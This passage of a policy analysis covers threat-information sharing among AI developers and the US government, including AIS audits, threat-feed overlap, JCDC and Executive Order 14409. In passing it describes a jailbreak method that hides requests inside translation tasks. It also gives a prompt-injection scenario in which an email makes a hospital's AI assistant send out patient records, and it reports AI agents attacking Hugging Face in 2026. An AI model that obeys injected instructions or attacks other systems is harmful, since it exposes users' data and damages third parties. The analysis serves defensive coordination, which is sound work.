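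The harm from their absence differs from company to company. xAI offers its Grok models to many people. A state hacking group that OpenAI bans can switch to Grok, and xAI's staff would have to recognize it without OpenAI's evidence. Members also learn nothing from what xAI sees. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI shares such information, but its staff may still do so informally, since security staff at different companies often know one another.

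The newer American labs have less to report because they have fewer users, but they may need help more. Former OpenAI leaders founded both Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, so a spy looking for advanced training methods might target them, hoping to find a smaller security team. These labs are unattractive partners because they would mostly receive information rather than contribute it. Members still have a reason to help them, because a state that steals a method from a small lab can use it to compete with the large ones.

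Mistral could report attacks that reach European companies first. It also publishes the weights of many of its models, as several Chinese developers do. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, so attackers don't need to steal the weights and the developer has no account to ban. Warnings about suspicious accounts don't help with those copies, but findings about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities are still useful, especially if the developer receives them before releasing the weights.

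Whether to admit Chinese developers is the hardest membership question. The distillation that Forum members want to detect reportedly comes from China, and describing their detection methods would help a company avoid being caught. American developers would also have to assume that a Chinese company might pass what it received to its government. Both concerns are weaker for general advice on preventing a model from helping to build a biological weapon, which both sides could publish or exchange through officials. For most of what the Forum handles, though, excluding Chinese developers seems worthwhile to keep the members' trust.

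Each new member could also leak secrets, so the Forum has a reason to grow slowly. But that reason is much stronger for details of an unreleased model than for the address of a hacker's server, which members could share with xAI or Mistral at little risk.

### Ways to get members to contribute

Sharing bodies have several tools against free riding, and some that attract members do little to make them contribute.

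| Remedy | Effect on joining | Effect on contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Deters members with little money | None directly |
| Tiers of access | Lets newcomers start small | Rewards those who send useful reports |
| Anonymous submission | Reassures companies that fear embarrassment | Makes reporting less risky but hides who is silent |
| Expulsion | May deter cautious companies | Strong, if members believe the threat |
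| Required contribution | Excludes companies with little to offer | Guarantees quantity but not quality |

A flat fee can make free riding more tempting. In the two-firm example, a fee of 0.5 per round lowers the value of staying in the group, and the weight firms must place on future payoffs to sustain sharing rises from 2/3 to 0.8. If the body waives the fee for firms that contribute, the required weight falls to 0.6. Gordon and colleagues suggest varying fees in this way and tying subsidies to how much a firm shares. They also describe a more ambitious scheme in which each firm pays for its partner's losses and receives a fixed subsidy in return, which gives it a strong reason to prevent those losses. But the body would have to verify each loss and know each firm's risk of a breach, and nobody can reliably price stolen model weights.

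Tiers work without such calculations. If a firm that sends nothing gets only a summary worth less than 1, contributing is the better choice even in a single round. But someone has to decide which reports are useful. The Forum's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks could help, although members would then have a reason to exaggerate their ratings.

Bouwman and colleagues note that bodies such as the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Anti-Phishing Working Group often require members to contribute information in return for access, which limits free riding but excludes those with too little to offer. A quota also encourages members to share whatever is easiest to count, and the coalition's volunteers showed how easily a contributor can fill a feed with newly registered domains. Mermoud and colleagues similarly warn lawmakers that people forced to share may send irrelevant, late or false information.

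Anonymity conflicts with reciprocity, because members can't reward or punish a company they can't identify. As a partial solution, the body's staff could know who sent each report without telling the members. The staff could then grant access according to contributions and speak privately to a company that had stopped contributing. With six members, companies could still often guess the sender, since a jailbreak that works on only one company's model probably came from that company.

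The threat of expulsion sustains sharing in the two-firm example, but the Forum would struggle to carry it out. It would lose anything the expelled company might have reported later, and the company would become a less informed target for attackers. Suspension is a more believable threat, but it must be long enough to deter withholding. If a firm loses access for only two rounds, it still gains by withholding unless it values future rounds as much as the present one. If it loses access for three, sharing is sustained as long as the firm values each round at least about 0.81 times as much as the one before.

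Tiered access probably suits the Frontier Model Forum best, particularly for admitting outsiders. The Forum has said it wants to share with the wider AI safety community some tools that are too sensitive to publish. It could start by giving a newer lab its test sets and urgent warnings, which would be little burden to members, and offer the full exchange once the lab had contributed a few findings that members could use.

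## What information is shared, how good it is and how fast it arrives

A member's report helps another company only if that company can use it and gets it in time. The longest public record on both points comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA launched in March 2016 to carry out the 2015 sharing law. Participants' computers send threat indicators to CISA, where software checks them for personal information and refers doubtful cases to an analyst. CISA then relays the indicators to other participants' computers without naming the source. The law also required inspectors general, the government's internal auditors, to review this sharing every two years. Their reports contain the kind of figures that the Frontier Model Forum has not published about its own exchange.

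### The AIS record

Most of the figures below come from the DHS inspector general's latest audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The 2016 indicator count comes from an earlier one, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared |
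|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Nearly 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

The yearly totals overstate how much distinct information was shared. AIS has one collection for federal agencies, one for all participants, and a small one for companies with a closer agreement with CISA. The totals add these collections together, so an indicator that appears in more than one is counted more than once. In 2018, federal agencies received about 4 million indicators and private participants received 407,831, all of which were also in the federal figure. A company therefore had access to less than a tenth of the yearly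 total.

The totals may also be wrong. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors tried and failed to confirm the jump to 12 million indicators in 2020. CISA employees had no direct access to the databases because the agency had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018 for lack of staff. They showed the auditors two diagrams of the system that differed on whether data flowed back out of the archive.

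Very few participants in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) shared indicators with CISA. DHS OIG found that 2 of 188 did so in 2017 and 9 of 252 in 2018. AIS was free and open to organizations that contributed nothing, which encouraged free riding, but some participants also lacked the means to contribute. Smaller agencies and companies could describe a threat in an email but couldn't convert it into the format that AIS required. CISA could offer them little help. Nobody worked on AIS full time in either year, and the program's manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.

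### Why AIS shrank after 2020

Participation and the number of indicators shared both fell after 2020, but mostly in different years. In 2021 the number of participants halved, while indicators fell by 18%. In 2022 participants fell by 10% and indicators by 92%.

A single federal agency caused most of the fall in volume. The inspector general's September 2024 audit found that the agency had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, noted that another agency had taken over the work. The outgoing agency shared about 9 million indicators in 2021, and its successor shared 16,697 in 2022. The whole federal collection shrank by 96%, from 9,484,158 indicators to 413,834, according to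 FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

The auditors blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's failure to recruit and keep them. One major organization learned about AIS only through its own research. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and the auditors tried repeatedly to interview its senior leaders about the decision. But more than 150 participants had left the year before, so the pause can't explain most of the decline.

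Some of the later losses may have been participants that never upgraded to the new version of AIS, which CISA introduced in March 2022. CISA shut down the old version in May 2023, and the number of non-federal participants fell from 117 to 71 that year. The new version was more than three years late because CISA was waiting for an industry body to finish the underlying data standards.

CISA agreed with all 11 recommendations in the four audits from 2020 to 2025, but it did not always do what the auditors asked. When they asked for a way to verify the number of indicators, CISA pointed to a new score that rates whether other sources support an indicator. DHS OIG rejected this answer because the score did not help produce a reliable count. In response to the 2024 audit, CISA said it was evaluating AIS and considering alternatives. It has since planned to merge AIS into a broader platform, Threat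 Intelligence Enterprise Services, that would target specific groups of participants.

The 2025 audit's only recommendation was that CISA decide whether AIS was worth keeping once the 2015 law expired. AIS cost an average of $1 million a month to run. CISA replied that it had no immediate plans to end the service and expected to finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 30, 2026.

### Why volume says little about value

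The total rose almost tenfold in 2024, again because of one participant. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of the two main collections, or 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, roughly 40% more than in 2023.

The platform passes on indicators contributed by its own customers, which may reflect attacks on many organizations. In that respect, AIS depended less on one company's view of the internet than one would infer from the percentages. But AIS would lose most of its volume if the platform left, as happened with the federal agency in 2022.

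A few contributors can supply most of the volume because machines produce most indicators. A company with sensors across the internet could log 10,000 addresses a day that are scanning for open ports, or 3.65 million a year. An AI developer that spends a month investigating a break-in might find 20 servers the attackers used. Those 20 would barely change the yearly total, but they could be the only indicators on the list that another developer needs.

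Judging AIS by volume would also be a misleading way to measure its efficiency. If the service cost $12 million in both 2023 and 2024, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 to just over $1 because one company signed up.

The agencies receiving the data did not see a tenfold change either. According to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by seven inspectors general, the Energy Department received 180,790 indicators and defensive measures through AIS in 2023 and 274,972 in 2024. The Justice Department's count fell from 184,310 to 123,172, although the second figure may leave out defensive measures. CISA had made the whole collection available to both departments, so they may have filtered out most of the new material or counted it differently.

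SANS criticized the 2024 audit for measuring how much data passed through AIS instead of whether it prevented attacks. It also objected that the auditors had assessed AIS largely without considering CISA's other ways of sharing information, such as its public list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The criticism is fair, but AIS's few contributors and shrinking membership are a problem however its performance is measured.

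In a September 2023 report on sharing with critical infrastructure, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the National Cyber Director set outcome-based performance measures and that CISA assess whether agencies had the right mix of central and sector-specific channels. In a later review of the 2015 law, GAO noted that agencies had also planned to make it easier to declassify and distribute the parts of classified indicators that need not stay secret. An AI-ISAC could adopt outcome measures from the start, such as the number of warnings that led a member to block something and the number that arrived before an attack.

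### Missing context and false alarms

No audit measured what share of the indicators from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) carried useful context, and the closest figures are users' opinions. For the 2020 audit, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general asked ten federal agencies and seven companies about quality. Eleven of the 17, including six of the companies, said the indicators lacked the background they needed to choose a response. Five found AIS effective or helpful, and one agency had no opinion. Six users said they had to fill in missing details from other sources.

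Two years later, the auditors heard much the same from three agencies and five non-federal participants, who said that most indicators lacked enough context to act on. By the 2025 audit the feedback had turned positive, but it came from only ten private participants. The auditors had approached 135 organizations, and no federal agency replied. Participants who had stayed with AIS and answered were probably more satisfied than those who had left.

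A recipient who gets an IP address without context can't tell whether it belongs to a server that controls malware or to an infected home computer that somebody has since cleaned. If the recipient doesn't know when the source saw the address, blocking it may be pointless. The older version of AIS made some of the fields for these details optional and restricted others, so even a conscientious contributor couldn't always add them.

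A wrong indicator can do more harm than a missing one. If a company's firewall automatically blocks every listed address, one bad entry can cut employees off from a legitimate service. Participants told the auditors that some indicators in the public collection turned out to be harmless. CISA responded by improving its list of known safe addresses, which AIS checks before sending anything out. Some federal users could filter out doubtful indicators themselves, but others had neither the tools nor the expertise.

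Users told CISA that poor sorting bothered them more than the quantity of data. Some security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so a company needs to know which ones concern its industry. Some participants avoided uncategorized data entirely. The Energy Department reported "information-sharing fatigue" among its industry partners, who received large numbers of poorly described indicators. The Forum's preference for a few well-defined categories would avoid much of this problem.

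AIS also lacks collections for individual sectors, which makes it a poor channel for AI developers. A developer could use it to report the address of a hackers' server, but a description of suspicious customer accounts would go to every participant in the public collection, including some abroad. Federal agencies have been reluctant to share in that collection for similar reasons.

### Where the time goes

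AIS relays indicators in real time, but recipients can still get them too late. IC OIG reported that the Treasury's security operations center received information from CISA several weeks or months after the attackers were active. Another Treasury office, which passes warnings to banks, said it received adequate information in time. The operations center defends the department's own network, so it may have needed the information sooner. The center also chose not to connect to AIS directly and got CISA's indicators through a commercial aggregator, which could have added a delay.

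The same review judged that agencies generally shared information on time, which it defined as in real time or as quickly as operations allowed. An agency could meet that standard by sending the address of an attacker's server the day it finished its investigation, even if the investigation had taken two months. A company trying to block the attack would measure the delay from when the attackers first used the server.

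Most of the delay probably arises before anyone sends the information, in steps that faster software does not speed up. The victim has to notice the intrusion, work out which traffic was malicious and get permission to share the result. If the information came from intelligence sources, officials may also have to declassify it. The Treasury complained that officials had often removed the context by the time they declassified information.

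Companies also have to trade speed against context. A company can send a bare address within minutes, or it can spend a week finding out what the attackers did with it. Defense Department units reported that other agencies sometimes took weeks to supply enough information to act on. It would be sensible to send the address at once, labeled as unconfirmed, and explain it later. The recipient could then search its logs immediately and wait for the explanation before blocking anything important.

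### What low overlap between threat feeds implies

Companies can also get indicators from threat feeds, lists that security firms, volunteers and public bodies update continually. Two academic studies compared the contents of different feeds, and both found little overlap.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malicious file fingerprints, some free and some paid, by size, overlap, speed and accuracy. Most addresses appeared in only one feed, and even feeds that resembled each other often had only about 10% of their entries in common. The researchers tested coverage with a network telescope, a large block of unused addresses monitored for scans. Most feeds listed fewer than 2% of the scanners it detected, and coverage of the largest scanners was only around 10%.

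Researchers measured delay by comparing when different threat feeds first listed the same address. They found no simple rule for predicting which feed would be faster or better. Large feeds weren't reliably better, and feeds that relied on volunteers weren't always slower than those that collected their own data.

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared paid threat indicators from two leading vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. For the 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the vendors' indicators overlapped on average. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one published it about a month after the other, on average.

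A rough calculation shows how much both vendors might have missed. Suppose each has 1,000 indicators for a group, and 40 appear on both lists. If each vendor found its indicators independently and at random, the 4% overlap would suggest that each had found about 4% of a total of around 25,000. Together they would have 1,960, or about 8%. But vendors don't sample at random. If one mostly serves European companies and the other American ones, their lists would overlap less than chance predicts, and the true total would be smaller than this estimate.

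Low overlap between vendors' lists of indicators has two possible explanations. Each vendor may see only part of a common pool of attacks, in which case combining the lists would help their customers a great deal. Or the hackers may set up new servers for each victim, which would make one victim's list of little use to another however quickly it arrived. The overlap figures are consistent with both explanations, but a center could test them by checking how often one member's indicators later appear in another member's logs.

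No single center is likely to see most of what attackers do. If an AI-ISAC reports no attacks, its members shouldn't assume that none are happening. They also can't confirm most warnings by checking other lists, since a genuine indicator will usually appear on only one. The center would do better to collect indicators from several sources and say where each came from than to promise complete coverage.

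Buyers of commercial threat intelligence seem to have accepted its gaps. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used it, and they worried less about coverage than about their analysts' time. They valued vendors that selected and explained threats so their own staff didn't have to. This is an argument for an AI-ISAC to spend money on analysts before more data.

### How long AI threat information stays useful

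The audits and feed studies deal mainly with addresses, domains and files. AI developers also want to share jailbreaks, patterns among accounts and findings about what models can do, all of which work differently from addresses. No published study has measured how long these remain useful, so the comparison below is a judgment based on how each works.

| Information | How long it stays useful | What another developer can do with it | What it reveals about the source |
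|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address of an attacker's server | Days or weeks for blocking; longer for searching old logs | Block it and search its logs at once | That someone attacked the source and it noticed |
| Jailbreak | Until developers fix it; the underlying method may last for months | Test it on its own models, then retrain or add a filter | A weakness in the source's product |
| Cluster of distillation accounts | Days for account names; weeks or months for habits behind them | Look for matching accounts, if it records the same details | Who some customers are and how the source detects misuse |
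| Dangerous-capability finding | Months, until similar models are common | Run the same test and prepare safeguards | What an unreleased model can do |

The address of an attacker's server is the easiest kind of threat information to share, because every company has a firewall that can block it and the address reveals little about the company that found it. It also loses its value fastest, because attackers can rent another server in minutes and the old address may then pass to an innocent customer. But even when an address is no longer worth blocking, a recipient that has kept its logs can search them for it and may find that hackers got in last month.

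The exact wording of a jailbreak may stop working once a developer trains a filter on it, but the method behind it can still work. For example, if a jailbreak hides a dangerous request inside a translation exercise, a filter that recognizes one version may miss another in a different language, and the next model may be vulnerable again. Developers should share an explanation of why a jailbreak works along with the prompt. A leaked explanation would help an attacker more than the prompt alone, so the developer sharing it has to trust the recipients or fix its own model first.

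Information about accounts that rivals use to distill a model is harder to act on. A list of account names from one developer is of little use to another, because a rival can register under different names. The patterns that link the accounts may also appear at the second developer, but it can search for them only if it keeps comparable records. It would also have to rule out legitimate customers before banning anyone, and by then the rival may have collected the outputs it wanted.

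A capability finding is useful because it gives other developers time to build safeguards before they release a similar model, but it doesn't give them anything to block. A delay of a few weeks in sharing the finding matters little to a rival that is several months behind, but a lot to one that plans to release its model next week.

A simple model shows how differently delay affects these kinds of information. If an item's value halves every *H* days, the share that remains after a delay of *D* days is 2^(−*D*/*H*). The half-lives here are illustrative, and the 30-day delay matches the average gap between the two commercial vendors.

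| Information | Assumed half-life | Value left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 7 days | 5% |
| Jailbreak method | 60 days | 71% |
| Capability finding | 180 days | 89% |

The information that loses its value fastest also tends to reveal the least about its source. Companies can therefore have their lawyers approve the sharing of addresses in advance, so that an analyst can send one without asking. A capability finding can wait for a careful review, since it would lose about 3% of its value in a week under the same assumptions. Distillation accounts are harder to share because they need both speed and care. A developer could first send only the prompt template, then disclose account details to a company that finds a match.

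### Disclosure delays in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly information about AI systems comes out. Both involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and neither was an attack by a state.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were the likely cause. It published a detailed account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on August 26, just over six weeks after the attack ended.

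The other incident involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It happened in June, and the Australian government received a report of it in September. The dates alone don't show whether the delay came from slow discovery, a long investigation or reluctance to report.

These dates are weak evidence about how fast developers would warn one another of a state attack. A developer attacked by state hackers has less to hide than one whose own agents caused harm, which may face lawsuits and investigations. A company might also send an address to five other security teams within hours under a confidentiality agreement, yet take months to tell a government or the public. On the other hand, outsiders can date only the incidents that someone eventually disclosed, so the known delays may be shorter than is typical.

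In July, Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own agents. Hugging Face isn't a member of the Forum, so it wasn't part of the developers' private exchange, but its public notice gave all developers a reason to check their own systems. An AI-ISAC would need to take reports from victims like Hugging Face, who may know they were attacked long before anyone knows whose system was responsible.

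## What the government brings to the exchange

An intelligence agency may know which company a foreign government plans to attack before the company notices anything, while a victim like Hugging Face may know of an attack but not who was behind it. Developers can't get that kind of advance warning from one another. A government partner can also bring competitors together, reach industries that AI developers rarely deal with, and prosecute attackers. The government's record in these roles is mixed. The Trump administration created several new channels in 2026, but it has not publicly assigned any of them the job of routinely telling developers when they are under attack.

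### What secret intelligence added in 2011

In May 2011, the Pentagon began a pilot program that is one of the few public tests of using government intelligence to defend companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, supplied signatures, or fingerprints of malicious code, to help protect 17 defense contractors, including Lockheed Martin. According to ExecutiveGov, the contractors' internet carriers used the signatures to filter incoming email. The carriers quarantined malicious messages and redirected traffic bound for dangerous sites, so the government did not have to monitor the contractors' networks itself.

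In August 2011, about midway through the planned 90-day pilot, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*.

Carnegie Mellon University then evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon and was less impressed. The Pentagon did not publish the study, but the Washington Post reported its main results in January 2012. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the Post's report, the pilot had detected 52 cases of malicious activity, and only two of those detections came from NSA data that the companies did not already have. Part of the reason was that the NSA's signatures were "stale when deployed" in the early stages, according to another summary, the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed,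 study finds*.

Two of 52 is about 4%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%, but even at 13% the companies would already have had the necessary data in nearly nine cases out of ten. Lynn's figures could still be accurate if one case covered many emails, or if most of the blocked attempts matched signatures the companies already had. The press accounts leave out how the counts were made and how serious the two extra cases were. The seriousness matters because one theft of a weapon design could do more harm than 50 ordinary infections.

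Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief official for cyber policy, replied in an interview reported in Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012). He said that most public-private partnerships added little to cybersecurity, but that this one had shown it could provide "some additional measure of protection." He acknowledged that it was imperfect and said the Pentagon would use the study's lessons to improve it. His defense is consistent with the counts, since two extra detections are some additional protection. The government continued the pilot and put DHS in charge of relations with the carriers in January 2012.

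Carnegie Mellon's researchers thought that companies with weaker defenses could benefit the most. The same is probably true of frontier developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already see enough as cloud providers that few NSA signatures would be new to them. A lab with a small security team might learn more, but it is less likely to employ anyone with a security clearance. In 2011 the carriers got around that problem by holding the secret data for the contractors. Cloud providers could do the same for AI labs that rent computers from them, although the largest providers also compete with those labs.

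The pilot tested only signatures, which security companies also collect, so it isn't surprising that the contractors already had most of them. Companies are unlikely to overhear foreign officials choosing which lab to steal from, naming a researcher they hope to recruit, or discussing a model they have already copied. The Carnegie Mellon counts don't show how valuable a government warning based on such conversations would be. Classification limits how widely the government can share either kind of intelligence.

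### JCDC and the power to convene

The government's main body for bringing companies together on cybersecurity is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which CISA established in August 2021. Officials and companies use it to plan defenses and exchange information during attacks. By May 2024 it had 321 partner organizations, with direct representation from 12 critical infrastructure sectors, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024).

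JCDC expects companies to send people who work on threat analysis, software flaws or incident response. National policy belongs in other forums, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* that this was hard because many companies were used to dealing with the government through lawyers and government affairs staff, and some of those she wanted to take part competed with one another.

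The advisory committee, which included executives and former officials, reviewed JCDC in the first half of 2024. The people who briefed it consistently described JCDC as valuable. Their strongest example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when intelligence moved in both directions in near real time. The committee also praised JCDC's work on the Log4Shell flaw, but found that JCDC spent too much effort on policy and had unclear rules for joining and taking part. It asked for clear criteria within 60 days, a directory of each partner's strengths, and exercises at least twice a year.

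Unnamed participants had been harsher in February 2024, telling Politico that JCDC was hampered by mismanagement, slow to act on their tips and short of technical experts, according to The Record. Easterly accepted part of the criticism, saying the government had not always been responsive or transparent. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, said it had been difficult to draw on resources from the rest of CISA and other agencies.

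In *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*, Easterly (2024) agreed with all three recommendations that October. The committee had asked for criteria within two months, but four months later CISA was still studying whom to admit and how to group its members. One option was to create smaller communities around shared problems, including AI. Such a group would suit AI developers, who have little use for warnings about factory control systems and would be reluctant to describe a new jailbreak to 320 other organizations.

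The committee's report is useful evidence of what participants thought, but it contains no count of attacks that JCDC helped to prevent. Both of its success stories involved public events, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Log4Shell flaw, and companies had little to lose by admitting that the flaw affected them. The theft of model weights would be less visible, and the first developer to notice might have a strong commercial reason to tell nobody. JCDC's record suggests that the government can gather companies quickly in a public emergency, but it offers much less support for the idea that companies will volunteer secrets at a routine weekly meeting.

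### The AI exercises and the playbook

JCDC has practiced for AI incidents. In June 2024 it ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security, a four-hour session in which more than 50 experts talked through a simulated attack involving an AI system, according to CISA. They met at a Microsoft office in Virginia. CISA's partners included the FBI, the NSA, the Defense Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the military's Cyber National Mission Force, according to CyberScoop (2024). Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks took part, and agencies from four allied countries observed.

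Few private bodies could assemble a group that includes both the FBI and military hackers. A developer could ask them both in one afternoon how they would respond to a theft of its model.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted a second exercise. The exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. About 150 specialists contributed across the two exercises. CISA published the finished version in January 2025 as the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook.

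Under the playbook, a company can voluntarily send JCDC information about an incident or vulnerability associated with an AI system, and CISA sets out the actions it may take in response. Suppose a hospital finds that hidden instructions in an email made its AI assistant send patient records to an unfamiliar address. The hospital could report the email, the address and the assistant's behavior. CISA could then ask whether other partners had seen the same thing, tell the developer whose model runs the assistant, and warn other hospitals. But CISA says only that it "may" take these actions, so a company that reports an incident can't count on an answer by a particular date.

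This example is close to the cyber incidents in AI-enabled systems that the exercises rehearsed. The playbook's wording also seems broad enough to cover the different problem of a developer whose weights are being copied. But that developer would need confidential help within hours, and a general invitation to share information does not guarantee it.

CISA's announcement quoted supporters from Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Stability AI. These companies mostly sell security products, and none belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Their selection doesn't show that the Forum's members rejected the playbook, since Microsoft and OpenAI had joined the first exercise. Still, a public partnership on AI threats brings customers to a security vendor, while it mainly obliges a frontier developer to explain its weaknesses. The secrets in an exercise are invented, so taking part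 doesn't show whether a developer would report a real one.

### Whether CISA could run a center

CISA has less capacity for an AI-ISAC than it had when it wrote the playbook. By May 2026 it had roughly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and the administration had proposed cuts of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Don Bacon, a Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on cyber matters, said the administration had weakened the agency and that Congress should expand it. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, called its capabilities "intentionally diminished."

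Both congressmen were arguing for more money, but the staffing figure would worry any prospective member of an AI-ISAC. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or a little over four full-time employees before holidays and sickness. Keeping two on duty would take about ten people. That is a small number for a federal agency, but CISA could not spare even one full-time employee for Automated Indicator Sharing in 2017 or 2018, when it had no comparable shortage. The analysts would also need to understand hacking and machine learning, and AI companies pay such people far more than the government does.

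CISA's workload has meanwhile grown. In August 2026 Nick Andersen, by then its acting director, told a security conference that defenders needed "ruthless prioritization" because AI was finding software flaws so quickly. CISA needs to prioritize too. If DHS opened an AI-ISAC, it could reduce the burden by letting companies lend analysts, as they do in other ISACs, and by limiting its role to intelligence and legal protection.

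### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

The administration chose a narrower problem to start with. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Under its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. (The Straits Times left CISA and its parent department off its list of the agencies involved, but the order names both.)

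The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 12 days after the deadline. It is meant to help manage the volume of software flaws being found. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and two companies scanning the same software may spend weeks on the same flaw.

A legal analysis on Mondaq and the officials' own statements describe roughly the following path from discovery to repair.

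| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Intake | A participant reports a flaw that an AI system has found |
| Validation | Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real |
| Removal of duplicates | It combines reports of the same flaw |
| Disclosure | It notifies the people who can fix the flaw through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon that CISA already uses |
| Prioritization | Engineers from companies and the government decide what to fix first |
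| Patching | The software's maker or volunteers repair it, and operators install the repair |

Suppose models at two developers find the same flaw in a free program that thousands of water utilities use. Without a clearinghouse, both developers might contact the three volunteers who maintain the program, send different descriptions and demand different deadlines. With Gold Eagle, the volunteers should receive one confirmed report and perhaps an engineer's help writing the patch. The utilities should then hear that this patch matters more than the 40 others they have yet to install.

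In this case the government's reach across sectors is useful, because no developer has a contact at every utility, and a bank has little reason to coordinate with volunteers who maintain free software. Participants also give up relatively little. Reporting a flaw in somebody else's program reveals nothing about a developer's customers or its next model, and the developer gets credit for the report. Companies will probably be much more willing to report such flaws to Gold Eagle than to describe their own security failures to an AI-ISAC.

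Outsiders can't yet judge how well the clearinghouse works. CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House would not name the participating companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. The report also warned that storing sensitive details about models and threats together in federal systems would make them a target. That risk is real for a list of unpatched flaws, which would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

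Gold Eagle is also deliberately limited in scope. A company that discovers an intruder must still use existing incident-reporting channels. The clearinghouse would tell a developer about a flaw in the software that protects its model weights, which could prevent a theft, but it would not tell the developer that a particular group had begun using the flaw against AI labs.

### Early access to new models

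Executive Order 14409 also gave the government a way to learn what new models can do. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber skills to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government and the developer can choose those partners together, so that a power company, for example, could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get a similar tool.

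Participation is voluntary, and the order bars using this process to create a license or any other required approval. Developers may still feel pressure to join. Gold reported that by July the administration had used export controls to restrict an Anthropic model, which it later reversed, and had asked OpenAI to limit a release. A company might reasonably join to avoid similar surprises, but it might also hesitate to volunteer a worrying test result to officials who could delay its product. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to face more searching questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, and noted that the system would have gaps if major developers stayed out.

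CAISI already had a similar channel. Under the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, the government would receive major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer, and the parties had no duty to publish results.

CAISI also chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies that test models for national security risks. Its first members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

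The government can make comparisons that companies would struggle to arrange themselves. A government laboratory can lawfully check a model's answers against secret knowledge about nuclear weapons, which an AI developer cannot do. CAISI could also notice if models from three rivals all learned the same dangerous skill within a month, then warn the rest of the industry in general terms, without showing any of the three the others' unreleased products. This would help share findings about dangerous capabilities, which competitors are reluctant to exchange directly.

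Most information in these channels goes from developers to the government. Under the June order, officials share the results of the classified tests with developers "as appropriate." A developer may therefore learn how its model scored without being told anything about who is trying to steal it.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the power to prosecute

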